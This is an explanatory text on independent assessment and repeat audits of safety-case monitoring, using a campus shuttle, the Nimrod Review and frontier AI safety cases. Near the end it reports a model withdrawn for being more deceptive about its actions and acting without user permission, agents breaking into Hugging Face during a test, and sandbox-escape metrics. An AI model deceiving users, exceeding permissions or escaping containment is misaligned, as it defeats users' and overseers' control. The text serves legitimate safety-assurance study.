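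The people who wrote the argument should help with the review but not lead it. Leveson describes defensive avoidance, the tendency to avoid a subject that is stressful or conflicts with other goals, and an injury that their own analysis missed is a very stressful subject. Reviewers also need to guard against hindsight, because after an accident someone can usually find a reading in the logs that looks like a warning. They should count a reading as a warning only if it crossed a threshold that was in place before the accident.

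Another of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-indicators checks whether the repair worked by looking for unexpected violations higher in the argument after the developers have updated the lower-level indicators. If passengers keep getting hurt at stops after the developers add the door metric, the developers have probably fixed one example of the problem without fixing its cause.

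## How independent assessors judge the monitoring

An independent safety assessor is a person or body outside the development team who judges whether a safety case is adequate. When reviewing the monitoring, the assessor judges whether the operator would notice in time if an important part of the argument failed. The developers already believe that the operator would, so an assessor who only confirms that they filled in the matrix adds little.

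### Grades of independence

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has three grades of independence for assessors: a person who took no part in the work, a separate department, or a separate organisation with its own management and resources. In the first edition, one table sets minimum grades for assessments over the system's whole life, with higher grades where a failure could cause worse harm. Another table sets the minimum by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be.

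| Minimum independence | Worst harm | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Minor injury | 1 |
| Person or department | One death, or serious permanent injury | 2 |
| Department or organisation | Several deaths | 3 |
| Organisation | Very many deaths | 4 |

Where the table allows two grades of independence, the choice depends on how new and complicated the design is and how much experience the team has with similar designs. Intertek (2026), a company that sells these assessments, describes independence under the standard as "not fixed" and offers to act as the independent organisation from SIL 3 upwards.

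ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D and grades of independence from I0 to I3. At ASIL B, an assessment of functional safety is only recommended, but if one is done, the assessor must not be the person who did the work (I0). The assessor must come from a different team at ASIL C (I2) and from a different department or organisation at ASIL D (I3). I1, which applies to some smaller reviews, requires a check by a different person. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, says that compliance with ISO 26262 is necessary but generally not sufficient for a safe product.

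Under UL 4600, developers assess their own safety case, and an independent assessor then judges it. In the second edition, UL renamed the developers' check from "self-audit" to "self-assessment". The new name is better because "audit" suggests an independence that people checking their own work do not have.

British engineering bodies describe an independent safety assessor as someone who judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them, separately from anyone who designs, develops or operates it. In defence projects that engage an independent assessor, the safety case report should include the assessor's formal report, so the people who accept the risk can read both together.

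The campus shuttle could kill a pedestrian, so by IEC's measure of harm it needs at least an independent person or department to assess it. An outside assessor would be a better choice than the university's own safety office. The office had no part in the design, but it owns M1, the record of collisions and near misses, so it would be judging its own incident reports.

All of these grades concern the distance between the assessor and the developers. They do not ensure that the assessor reads anything.

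### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's reprint of the executive summary, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both.

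BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, and at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the work. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully, and rated H73 as tolerable when it dealt with the outstanding hazards.

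In November 2004, a section of the same ducting had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". But the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

QinetiQ was a separate company, so it met the highest grade of independence in IEC 61508. It was advising the MOD, not the manufacturer, so the usual worry about developers paying their own assessors does not explain the failure. If QinetiQ had sorted the hazards by severity and looked for open entries, it would probably have found H73 quickly. A completion percentage would have been less useful, because closing 60% of hazards can look like good progress.

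#### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave made recommendations in eight areas, based on four principles: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. He wanted an independent authority to regulate military airworthiness. He also wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, with a single risk register for each type of aircraft and a major role for the people who fly and maintain it. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had helped write its safety case and very few knew it existed.

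Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, proposed the name "risk case" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. In a statement that December, he welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new authority. However, Feakins and colleagues write that the MOD reviewed and rejected risk cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still uses the term "safety case", with almost the same definition that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

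The new authority's audits showed that people in military aviation had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. Too often, the cases stored evidence without connecting it to the claims. An assessor cannot check the monitoring of such a case, because it has no list of assumptions to compare with the metrics.

Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each aircraft's risk case. This would have taken the work away from contractors, but a regulator that owns a safety case has a stake in it and so is poorly placed to judge it. The manual makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, which seems better because the regulator can remain a critic.

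### Judging the process and judging the argument

Haddon-Cave's list of a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases includes audits that look at process rather than substance. He noted the same complaint in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

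For monitoring, judging the process means checking that people did what the plan said. Judging the argument means asking whether the plan would reveal a failure if everyone followed it. The same part of the shuttle's monitoring can pass one check and fail the other:

| Part of the monitoring | Process | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| M2, sensor disagreement | Did the developers check the count on schedule? | Would the count rise in fog? |
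| M4, operator response time | Did the control room log every call it received? | Does every call reach the control room? |
| Monthly drive to check the map (A5) | Did someone make the drive? | Would the driver notice that a crossing had moved? |
| Lock for overdue brake inspections (A4) | Did someone install the lock? | Does it stop a shuttle whose inspection is overdue? |

Process checks are quick, and two assessors will usually agree on the result. They can also find serious problems. The status of H73 was in BAE's own records, so a simple process check would have found it. But an assessor who checked only the process would approve M2 despite its weakness in fog.

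Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a list of common faults in safety cases, and a process check would miss several of them. For example, an early chapter might contain an unsupported assumption that two safety systems are far enough apart for one fire not to destroy both. Later chapters then treat this assumption as fact. The same could happen to the shuttle's independence assumption (A3) if a later section quoted the one-in-a-million figure without mentioning the assumption. An assessor can catch this by tracing each important number back to where it first appears.

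ONR also describes large safety cases that people review one document at a time and then assume are fit for purpose because every document is signed. Other safety cases leave problems to an action plan with no firm dates, much as BAE recommended further work on the Nimrod. ONR advises people to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", because expert judgement in safety cases usually supports the claims being made.

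Safety cases for frontier AI can have similar gaps. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument in which test evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. An assessor checking only the process would find a claim, evidence and a link. An assessor of the argument would ask why the system's failure to carry out attacks in those tests implies that it would fail elsewhere. The answer would contain assumptions, such as that attackers have no better prompting techniques than the testers, and each assumption would need a row in the matrix.

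Diagrams can make an argument look stronger than it is. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and he warns that people find complexity comforting. He also cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who observed that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody skilled enough to challenge its assumptions.

### What an assessor does with an indicator set

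Suppose the university adopts the metrics and checks from the earlier triage, runs the shuttle for a year and then hires an assessor. With so few elements, the assessor can examine every row of the matrix, but in a large safety case they have to choose which rows to examine.

#### Choosing the rows

The assessor should choose the rows without the developers' help, starting from the list of argument elements rather than the list of indicators, and should spend most of the time on the most critical rows. Suppose a safety case has 250 elements and the assessor has time to check 20 in depth. Four of the 40 most critical elements have monitoring that does not work, and the monitoring of all the others works. If the assessor picks 20 elements at random from the whole list, the chance of including at least one of the four is about 29%, compared with about 95% if they pick at random from the 40 most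 critical.

The assessor should check every single support, and also a few rows from the bottom of the ranking, in case the developers ranked something wrongly.

#### Tracing the data

For each chosen row, the assessor traces the metric back to its raw data. For example, they could calculate M2 themselves from one day's camera and lidar recordings and compare the result with the reported figure. This would reveal a calculation error but not events missing from the recordings.

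To find missing events, the assessor has to start from something that really happened. For M4, they could ride the shuttle to a spot without network coverage, press the help button and look for the call in the control room's log. With the operator's permission and the shuttle out of service, they could also disconnect a data feed for an hour to see whether anyone notices.

#### Asking why an element has no metric

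Some elements can reasonably go without a live metric, but each needs a recorded reason. For A4, the reason is the lock on the shuttle, so the assessor asks when someone last tested the lock. For A2, the reason is the comparison of test images each term, so the assessor asks to see the latest comparison.

"It has never happened" is a poor reason for having no metric, because the same reasoning made people complacent about the Nimrod. "We could not find a way to measure it" is more honest, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Developers who give this reason should also say what they do instead, such as suspending the service in conditions where the element might fail.

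#### Following violations to their end

The assessor should pick several violations and find out when the metric crossed its threshold, when somebody noticed, who decided what to do, and what changed. A closed entry does not prove that the problem was fixed, since the MOD team dealt with H73 by rating it tolerable. The assessor should also compare old and new versions of the thresholds, in case the developers ended the violations by rewording a claim.

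A record without violations also needs an explanation. For example, if the taxiing aircraft's safeguard worked as well as it did in testing, it would violate its indicator in nearly half of all batches. The chance of ten batches in a row without a violation would then be about one in 600, so a log showing this would probably mean that the safeguard had improved or that somebody was not recording its failures.

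#### Grading the findings

The assessor can grade each finding by the harm that could go unnoticed. These are examples of what they might find on the shuttle:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A failure could cause serious harm before anyone noticed | The visibility sensor works, but nobody has decided how much fog should stop the service | Suspend the service in fog until there is a rule |
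| Major | The monitoring misses part of what it should detect | Calls from places without coverage never reach M4 | Repair by an agreed date |
| Minor | A lapse that would not hide a failure for long | Nobody compared pedestrian numbers with the survey last term | Make the comparison now |
| Observation | No effect on safety | The safety report includes M5, on-time arrivals | Remove it from the report |

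The number of findings is a poor summary, because one critical finding matters more than twenty minor ones. The report should name an owner and a date for every finding above an observation. The assessor should describe the problem but leave the developers to design the solution, so that the assessor isn't judging their own work at the next visit.

### How reliably assessors find gaps

No established figure exists for how often assessors find the gaps in a safety argument, and the evidence from practice is indirect. The Nimrod case shows that an adviser can miss almost everything by not reading, but not how much a careful reader would find. The three engineers in Wei and colleagues' experiment wrote arguments of different lengths for the same device, so careful assessors probably differ too.

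A direct test of assessors would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a sound safety case, remove the monitoring for ten important elements, and ask assessors to find the gaps. If one assessor found seven, the measured success rate would be 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the test would need many assessors or many gaps. It would also overstate assessors' ability if the researchers created only gaps that were easy to think of.

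The test would also show whether a second assessor is worth the cost. If two assessors each find 70% of the gaps and their misses are independent, together they find 91%, but the second finds no new gaps if training or habit leads both to miss the same ones.

How reassuring a clean report should be depends on how often the assessor finds serious gaps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safety case has a serious gap, and that an assessor finds such a gap 70% of the time and never reports a false one. After a clean report, the chance of a gap falls to about 23%. If the assessor finds gaps only 30% of the time, it falls only to about 41%, so the university has learned very little from the assessment it paid for.

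### Audit regimes in force and in preparation

British nuclear regulation comes closest to examining the monitoring. Under Licence Condition 15, the operator of a nuclear site must have arrangements for the "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". A full periodic safety review usually happens every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to identify its key assumptions, the basis for them and how sensitive the conclusions are to them. The case should also specify the inspection and testing needed to maintain safety, and reflect operating experience.

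These expectations cover much of what an indicator audit looks for, but ONR's list of eight qualities doesn't include checking that each assumption has a metric. ONR also says that operators usually consider incidents as part of the longer-term periodic review, and it wants more direct links between operating experience and the current safety case. Periodic reviews are ten years apart, which is far too long to wait to learn that an assumption has failed.

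The UN regulation on automated driving combines an audit of the manufacturer with duties to report events in service. In earlier UN guidelines, one purpose of this reporting was to confirm the audit's safety assessment in the field. Such reporting tests the top claim of the argument, much as M1 tests C1. A manufacturer could report every collision correctly without anyone asking whether the assumption about the map had a metric, so coverage would come up only if the auditor chose to raise it.

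Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If the auditors check a developer against its own published safety framework, they will judge the process and won't examine assumptions that the framework leaves out. The audit could still cover monitoring if the auditors asked for the developer's list of assumptions and the metric for each. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. A register can help exclude dishonest or unqualified auditors, but it does not determine what auditors examine.

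In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to embedded evaluators from outside organisations. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

An evaluator who works inside a company is well placed to trace metrics to raw data, which visiting auditors often cannot do. The pledges give evaluators access, but they would have to take on the separate task of examining coverage. After months of working with staff, evaluators may also come to share their assumptions, so the companies could rotate evaluators or ask an outsider to review their conclusions.

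### Objections to independent assessment

Developers usually pay for their own assessments, and an assessor who fails too many clients may lose business. Some companies also sell advice. Intertek, for example, offers both gap reviews during a project and independent assessment for SIL 3 and above. An assessor who had advised on the choice of metrics would be reluctant to find them inadequate. A regulator could reduce the pressure by choosing the assessor and collecting the fee from the developer. A developer could at least agree in advance to a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and use different people for advice and assessment.

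The Nimrod case suggests that changing who pays would not be enough. QinetiQ's customer was the MOD, which had good reason to want a safe aircraft, but the MOD team also wanted to finish the task. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role. A short written list of what the assessor must read and test would have exposed the failure, because somebody would have had to sign that they had read the reports.

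Commercial secrecy is a second problem. A developer may refuse to publish a safety case that reveals how its product works, and AI developers also worry that describing weak monitoring could help an attacker. Confidentiality agreements let the assessor see everything, but then outsiders have to trust the assessor. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the assessor examined, how many rows they sampled and how they chose them, the number of findings at each grade, and which critical findings remain open. The RAF would have learned from such a summary that a catastrophic fire hazard on the Nimrod was still open.

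There is no agreed standard for adequate monitoring, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Two assessors can agree that falls on board (D2) have no metric and still disagree about whether they need one. A developer who dislikes one assessor's view could hire another. Inspectors can draw good questions from ONR's eight qualities, but the qualities don't include a pass mark, and a fixed one would bring back the problems of coverage percentages.

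An assessor could reach a decision without a pass mark by borrowing a test from British safety law. Operators must reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ONR warns that meeting a numerical target does not by itself show that a risk is ALARP. For monitoring, the assessor could ask which practicable metric or check would reveal a serious failure that the operator would otherwise miss.

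For D2, an engineer could add a metric in a few days, so there is no good reason to refuse. For A3, a roadside visibility sensor costs very little compared with the harm of a pedestrian's death. Adding a second lidar of a different design would be a closer decision, and two assessors could disagree about it. But their disagreement would have to be about costs and harms, which the university can also judge, and the developers could not settle the question by choosing an assessor with a lower standard.

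## Repeating the audit when the argument or the system changes

An audit describes one version of the argument, the system and the metrics. When any of these changes, a link the auditor confirmed may no longer hold, even though the matrix looks the same. The developers need to know which changes require a new audit and how much of the old one still applies.

### What should trigger a new audit

| Trigger | Shuttle example | Recheck first | Who would know |
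|---|---|---|---|
| Edited claim | The developers reword C4 to allow a minute | C4, C1 | Whoever edits the safety case |
| Software or model update | They retrain the pedestrian detector | C2, A2, A3, D1 | The software team |
| New operating area | The route gains a stop at the sports centre | A1, A2, A5 | The transport office |
| Changed data pipeline | The sensor log keeps every tenth image, to save storage | C2, A2, A3, D1 | The team that runs the logs |
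| Gradual change in practice | Operators take a shorter look at the video before they clear the shuttle to go | C4, C1 | Perhaps nobody |

A pipeline change is easy to overlook because the shuttle drives as it did before, and the team that runs the logs may not know that anyone uses them for safety. The simplest remedy is to ask on every change request, from any department, which metrics and argument elements the change could affect.

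That does not help when a supplier changes a component without notice, a risk Lee and colleagues raise for AI models. If the supplier publishes version numbers, the developers can at least record the number of every supplied component each day and treat a new number as a trigger for repeating the audit.

Responding to a violation also changes the argument or the system. The responses Ratiu and colleagues list include editing the safety case, adding indicators, restricting where the vehicles may go, changing maintenance intervals and retraining the software. For example, if the university halved the interval between brake inspections after a violation, the schedule in A4 would change, and the lock that stops a shuttle with an overdue inspection would need the new dates.

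Gradual change has no start date, and nobody files a change request for it. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system's boundary, from drift in the operating environment. The university's admissions office has a record of a rise in student numbers, which is environmental drift, but nobody keeps a record of operators becoming less careful, which is practical drift.

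To detect practical drift, Denney and Pai propose tracking a risk ratio, which is the current estimated probability of a harmful event divided by the level the approver accepted. An operator can calculate it at regular intervals and fit a straight line to the results. An upward slope suggests drift, and its steepness shows how fast the risk is growing. The method detects only changes that affect a metric in the risk model, so a yearly audit is still a sensible fallback.

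### What UL 4600 requires for updates

Clause 14.6.2 of UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates, according to Ratiu and colleagues. Under prompt element 14.6.2.2, developers who analyse the effect of an update on safety must also consider whether to update the indicators. This is weaker than requiring them to repeat the audit. A developer could consider M2, wrongly decide that it still works, and meet the requirement as Ratiu and colleagues describe it. Their account also mentions only software, so developers may have to look elsewhere in the standard for rules on a new route or a worn-out sensor.

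Note 9.1.4.6.3 concerns configuration management, the record of which version of each component is in use. Ratiu and colleagues read the note as requiring developers to tie indicator data to the configuration item it came from. This matters most when a fleet runs several versions at once. Suppose ten shuttles each have 2 sensor disagreements per 1,000 pedestrians, and an update to one of them raises its rate to 3. The fleet average is then 2.1, still below the threshold of 2.2, so the 50% increase on the updated shuttle goes unnoticed.

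Old data can hide a change in the same way. If the developers calculate M2 from all the data since launch, and the update reaches the whole fleet after forty weeks, the average will take another ten weeks to reach the threshold. If they counted the data from after the update separately, a single week on one shuttle would show about 105 disagreements where they expected 70, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

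But the developers can also separate the data too finely. They need forty days of data to detect small shifts in M2, and they will never collect that much if they release software every two weeks and restart the count each time. They should restart it only when an update changes something M2 depends on, such as the detector, a sensor or the logging software. A new door controller does not affect M2, so the old data still apply. This is a good reason to tie the data to components, as the note does, rather than to a version number for the whole vehicle.

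### Tracing a change through the argument

The procedure for a repeat audit has five steps:

1. **Compare** the old and new arguments, and list every element that someone has added, deleted or reworded. Compare the old and new lists of components and data sources as well, since many changes leave the text of the argument alone.
2. **Follow the dependencies** from each change, up to the claims that rely on it and across to the elements that share a metric or a data source with it.
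3. **Recheck the links** of every element reached in this way, including the type of link, the data source, the owner and the threshold.
4. **Restart the baseline** of any metric whose old data no longer apply.
5. **Retire orphan metrics**, meaning those that no longer support any element, and record the reason, the date and who agreed.

The order of the last three steps matters because if the developers retire a metric before they recheck its links, they may leave an element without a metric and have no reminder that it once had one. They should also keep the retired metric's data, because an investigator may need it after an accident.

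The second step is the hardest because it depends on somebody having written the dependencies down. One way to record them is with safety contracts, as in Jaradat and Punnekkat's method. Each contract lists a component's maximum failure rate, the assumptions behind that rate, and references to the related parts of the argument and the fault tree. The references work in both directions, so an engineer who edits the fault tree can find the claims that depend on it.

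The assumptions are the most useful part of the contracts for an auditor. The contract for the factory vehicle's control system has four, including that the system operates in an environment similar to the one where its failure rate was estimated. The contract for the whole hazard includes the assumption that the fault tree's logic and structure do not change. An engineer who plans to move the vehicle into a cold store, or to remove one of its lidars, could search the contracts for assumptions that the plan would break.

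The method does not do this search automatically. It reacts only to failures, and a vehicle in a cold store could break the assumption about its environment on its first day there, months before anything failed, so somebody has to read the contracts whenever a change is proposed.

A short contract for M2 could guarantee no more than 2.2 disagreements per 1,000 pedestrians over 200,000 pedestrians. It would assume that the shuttle has one camera and one lidar and that both write to the log, and it would refer to C2, A2, A3 and D1.

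### The shuttle loses its lidar

Suppose the manufacturer stops making the lidar, and the developers replace it with a second camera. They repeat the detection tests in daylight, and the two cameras pass. M2 compares the camera with the lidar, so the developers can no longer calculate it.

Only C1, C3 and C4 still have a metric, so coverage falls from 7 to 3 of the 11 elements. The shuttle has no metric for pedestrian detection, its most important task, or for any assumption or defeater. Yet no indicator shows a violation, because M1, M3 and M4 are within their thresholds and M2 has no value to compare with one. On a screen that lists only indicators with data, the operators would see three green rows instead of four.

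The developers could prevent this by counting missing data as a violation, so that somebody would have to explain any day without a figure for M2. The extra metrics from the triage would also reduce the loss. A1, A2 and A3 would keep their checks, because the camera can still count pedestrians and collect images, and the visibility sensor is separate, but C2 and D1 would have no checks.

#### A new metric with an old name

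The developers might be tempted to compare the two cameras and go on calling the result M2. The matrix would look the same as before, with seven rows marked, but two cameras are likely to miss the same pedestrians. Suppose each misses one in 1,000 and their errors correlate at 0.7, about the level that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for neural networks trained on the same images. Both cameras would then miss about 0.7 pedestrians in every 1,000. By the same formula as for the camera and lidar, the disagreement rate would be:

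1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6 per 1,000

The old M2 was 2 per 1,000, so the operators would see a large improvement even though joint misses would have risen from one in a million to 700 in a million. At 5,000 pedestrians a day, that is a rise from one joint miss every 200 days to three or four a day.

A lower limit on the metric would expose the problem. Somebody should investigate a rate of 0.6 where the safety case predicts 2, because it means that the misses are not independent or that the cameras miss far fewer pedestrians than the tests suggested.

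#### What the change affects

| Element | What the swap changes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | It refers to a sensor that the shuttle no longer has | Write a new assumption about two cameras, and estimate their joint miss rate |
| C2 | Its combined miss rate relied on A3 | Recalculate the rate and choose a new metric |
| A2 | The second camera sees the route from a different position | Add its images to the test set |
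| D1 | The lidar worked in the dark, and neither camera may | Suspend the evening service until there are night tests |
| D2 | Detection at a different distance may change how hard the shuttle brakes | Restart the baseline for deceleration |
| A5 | Slowing down for mapped crossings matters more if detection is weaker | Move it up the ranking |
| C1 | The predicted injury rate relied on C2, and a near miss may now be more likely to become an injury | Recalculate the prediction and M1's threshold |

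The swap does not affect C3, C4, A1 and A4, as long as the operator's video still comes from the original camera. The auditor should record that reason so the next auditor can see that someone considered these four rows.

D1 is the most surprising entry. The triage ranked detection at night third among the shuttle's metrics because the lidar still worked in the dark. Without the lidar, poor detection at night becomes one of the greatest dangers, although the text of D1 and the camera's performance at night have not changed. Comparing the old and new text would not reveal this, so the auditor has to repeat the ranking for every element that the change affects.

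The university should do all this before the swap. Better still, the developers could leave the lidar on the shuttle for a few weeks after the second camera takes over, recording but no longer controlling anything. The log would then show every pedestrian that the lidar detected and both cameras missed. If the cameras' errors correlated at 0.7, the developers would probably know within a day or two.

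### Keeping the metric when the safeguard changes

Operators can weaken a safeguard without replacing any parts. In Denney and Pai's example of a taxiing aircraft, operators delayed the disengagement, which then failed in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The estimated overrun probability rose from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49.

The four disengagements count as failures under the original standard. Denney and Pai insist that the metric "should not be modified" when operators relax the safeguard, so it must still count every disengagement that came later than the safety case allowed. If the operators had redefined a failure to match their new, later trigger, and only one of the four disengagements had missed that too, they would have counted one failure in ten, which is within the limit of two. Adding that result to the test results would have raised the estimated reliability from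 75% to 79%, even though the operators had weakened the safeguard.

This rule is compatible with restarting baselines because a metric's definition is separate from its data. After a change, the developers should keep the old definition and start a new series of data. They can adopt a new definition once somebody has changed the claim in the safety case, estimated the risk again and had the result approved. Using both definitions for a while would then help prevent anyone from mistaking a change in counting for a change in safety.

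#### How the estimate works

Denney and Pai update their estimates with Bayes' theorem. They start from the test results, 24 successes and 8 failures, and add the 6 successes and 4 failures from operation. That makes 30 successes in 42 attempts, so the estimated reliability falls from 75% to 71%. The safeguard acts only when the runway markings are hard to see, so they infer that the markings were hard to see on four occasions. They raise their estimate of how often this happens from 10 in 200 operations (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%). They then use a model of the aircraft's other safeguards to calculate the new probability of an overrun.

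Most of the increase comes from the markings. The estimate for obscured markings rose by a third, while the safeguard's estimated failure rate rose by a seventh. If the two multiply, the rise in the safeguard's failure rate alone would have produced a risk ratio of only about 1.13.

The two estimates also seem to count the same ten operations differently. The estimate for the safeguard counts the six operations without a failure as successes, which implies that the safeguard had to act in all ten. The estimate for the markings implies that it had to act in only four. By the same rough multiplication, the ratio would be about 1.7 if both estimates used four occasions and about 2.1 if both used ten. Denney and Pai describe their figures as illustrative, and the inconsistency doesn't affect the method, but an operator using the method with real data should record how many times the safeguard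 had to act.

Adding the new results to the old ones also dilutes the change. Denney and Pai state that their calculation assumes the tests are representative of real operations, but after the operators moved the trigger, the tests no longer represented the safeguard in use. If the true failure rate were now 40%, the combined estimate would take 64 operations to reach 35%. The field data alone already give 40%, but with only ten operations, the true rate could be anywhere between 12% and 74%. The operator should report both estimates and investigate any large gap between them.

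#### Comparing with the approved baseline

Denney and Pai comment that the change may be acceptably safe because the overrun risk stayed in the same category, but that the ratio still shows increasing risk. A company that repeated its audit only when a risk changed category would have waited until the operators also delayed emergency braking.

Small changes can also add up to a serious increase in risk. If five successive versions were each 1.49 times as risky as the one before, the last would be more than seven times as risky as the original. Each version's risk should therefore always be compared with the risk that somebody approved, which is how Denney and Pai define the ratio. They leave open what ratio should trigger action. For a harm as serious as a runway overrun, 1.5 seems a reasonable point to start asking questions.

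### Updating safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI models change their systems far more often than airlines or universities do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers could already write simple safety cases, but left the question of when and how to update them after deployment to further research. In the same year, Carlan and colleagues applied the idea of dynamic safety cases to frontier AI.

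Lee and colleagues build on this kind of work. They want three connected tools: a builder that updates a versioned safety case after every round of design or testing, a validator that government bodies or accredited assessors use to check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions. A registry would make it much easier to compare old and new arguments. Automatic updating is riskier, because software can insert the latest value of M2 into a safety case every day without anyone noticing that M2 now compares two cameras.

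OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that it believed structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

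The word "continuing" is important because it makes each resumption of training an occasion to re-examine the argument. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that a colleague outside the author's role writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and that every senior reviewer can veto the run. There must also be a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability. This plan attaches an action to an audit trigger, which the shuttle's developers never did. It still depends on somebody finding the problem, and an assumption without a metric can fail unnoticed.

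The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude the use of models inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

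OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as one of the company's new processes. It also covers the later stages, where a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, it depends mostly on monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). As the model gains wider access, its alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

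So the safety argument changes when a model moves to the next stage, even if the model stays the same. A metric of how often a model tries to escape its sandbox may be essential in training and irrelevant to a customer who runs the model without one. An assumption about alignment that the sandbox once backed up may become the only support for a claim. An auditor should repeat the ranking after a change of stage, as after the loss of the lidar.

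#### When the old evidence stops applying

A new version of a model can be worse than the old one in ways that matter for safety. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model was more deceptive about its own actions and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. A developer who reused the test results from GPT-6 Astra because the version number had changed only slightly would have relied on results that no longer held. Developers should measure new baselines for properties like honesty with every model.

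OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and some that it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, under this framework OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second rule is more important, because six months is a long time in this field. For example, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

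### Full and partial audits

A full audit rechecks every element of the argument, while a partial audit rechecks only those that a change could affect. The shuttle's argument has eleven elements. At fifteen minutes each, a full audit would take less than three hours, so there is little point in doing a partial one.

A full audit of a safety case with 250 elements takes about 63 hours, the same as the triage. If the developers update the software every month, repeating the full audit each time would take 750 hours a year, nearly half of one person's working time. If each update affects 20 elements, auditing only those elements would take 60 hours a year, or about 123 hours with one full audit added.

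The saving depends on tracing the dependencies correctly. If the auditor finds 95% of the affected elements, each update leaves one outdated link in the matrix. Each partial audit starts from the matrix left by the last one, so there would be twelve outdated links by the end of the year. The full audit should therefore start from the argument and the raw data, and preferably be done by people who did not do the partial audits.

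In the meantime, the auditor could test the tracing at each partial audit by rechecking ten randomly chosen elements that the change supposedly did not affect, which would add two and a half hours. With one link a month becoming outdated, the samples would include at least one outdated link during the year about 97% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. Finding one would show that the record of dependencies is incomplete, which is a good reason to bring the full audit forward.

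Some changes justify a full audit at once. A new top claim affects every element beneath it, and a new operating area can affect every assumption about the surroundings. Swapping a main sensor affected seven of the shuttle's eleven elements. Once a change affects more than about half of the argument, working out exactly which elements it affects probably takes longer than checking the rest.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the cost for a large developer. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then paused the use of its frontier models on research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet, and assessed workloads individually before letting them resume. A significant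 number were still on hold in mid-August, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays. The wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

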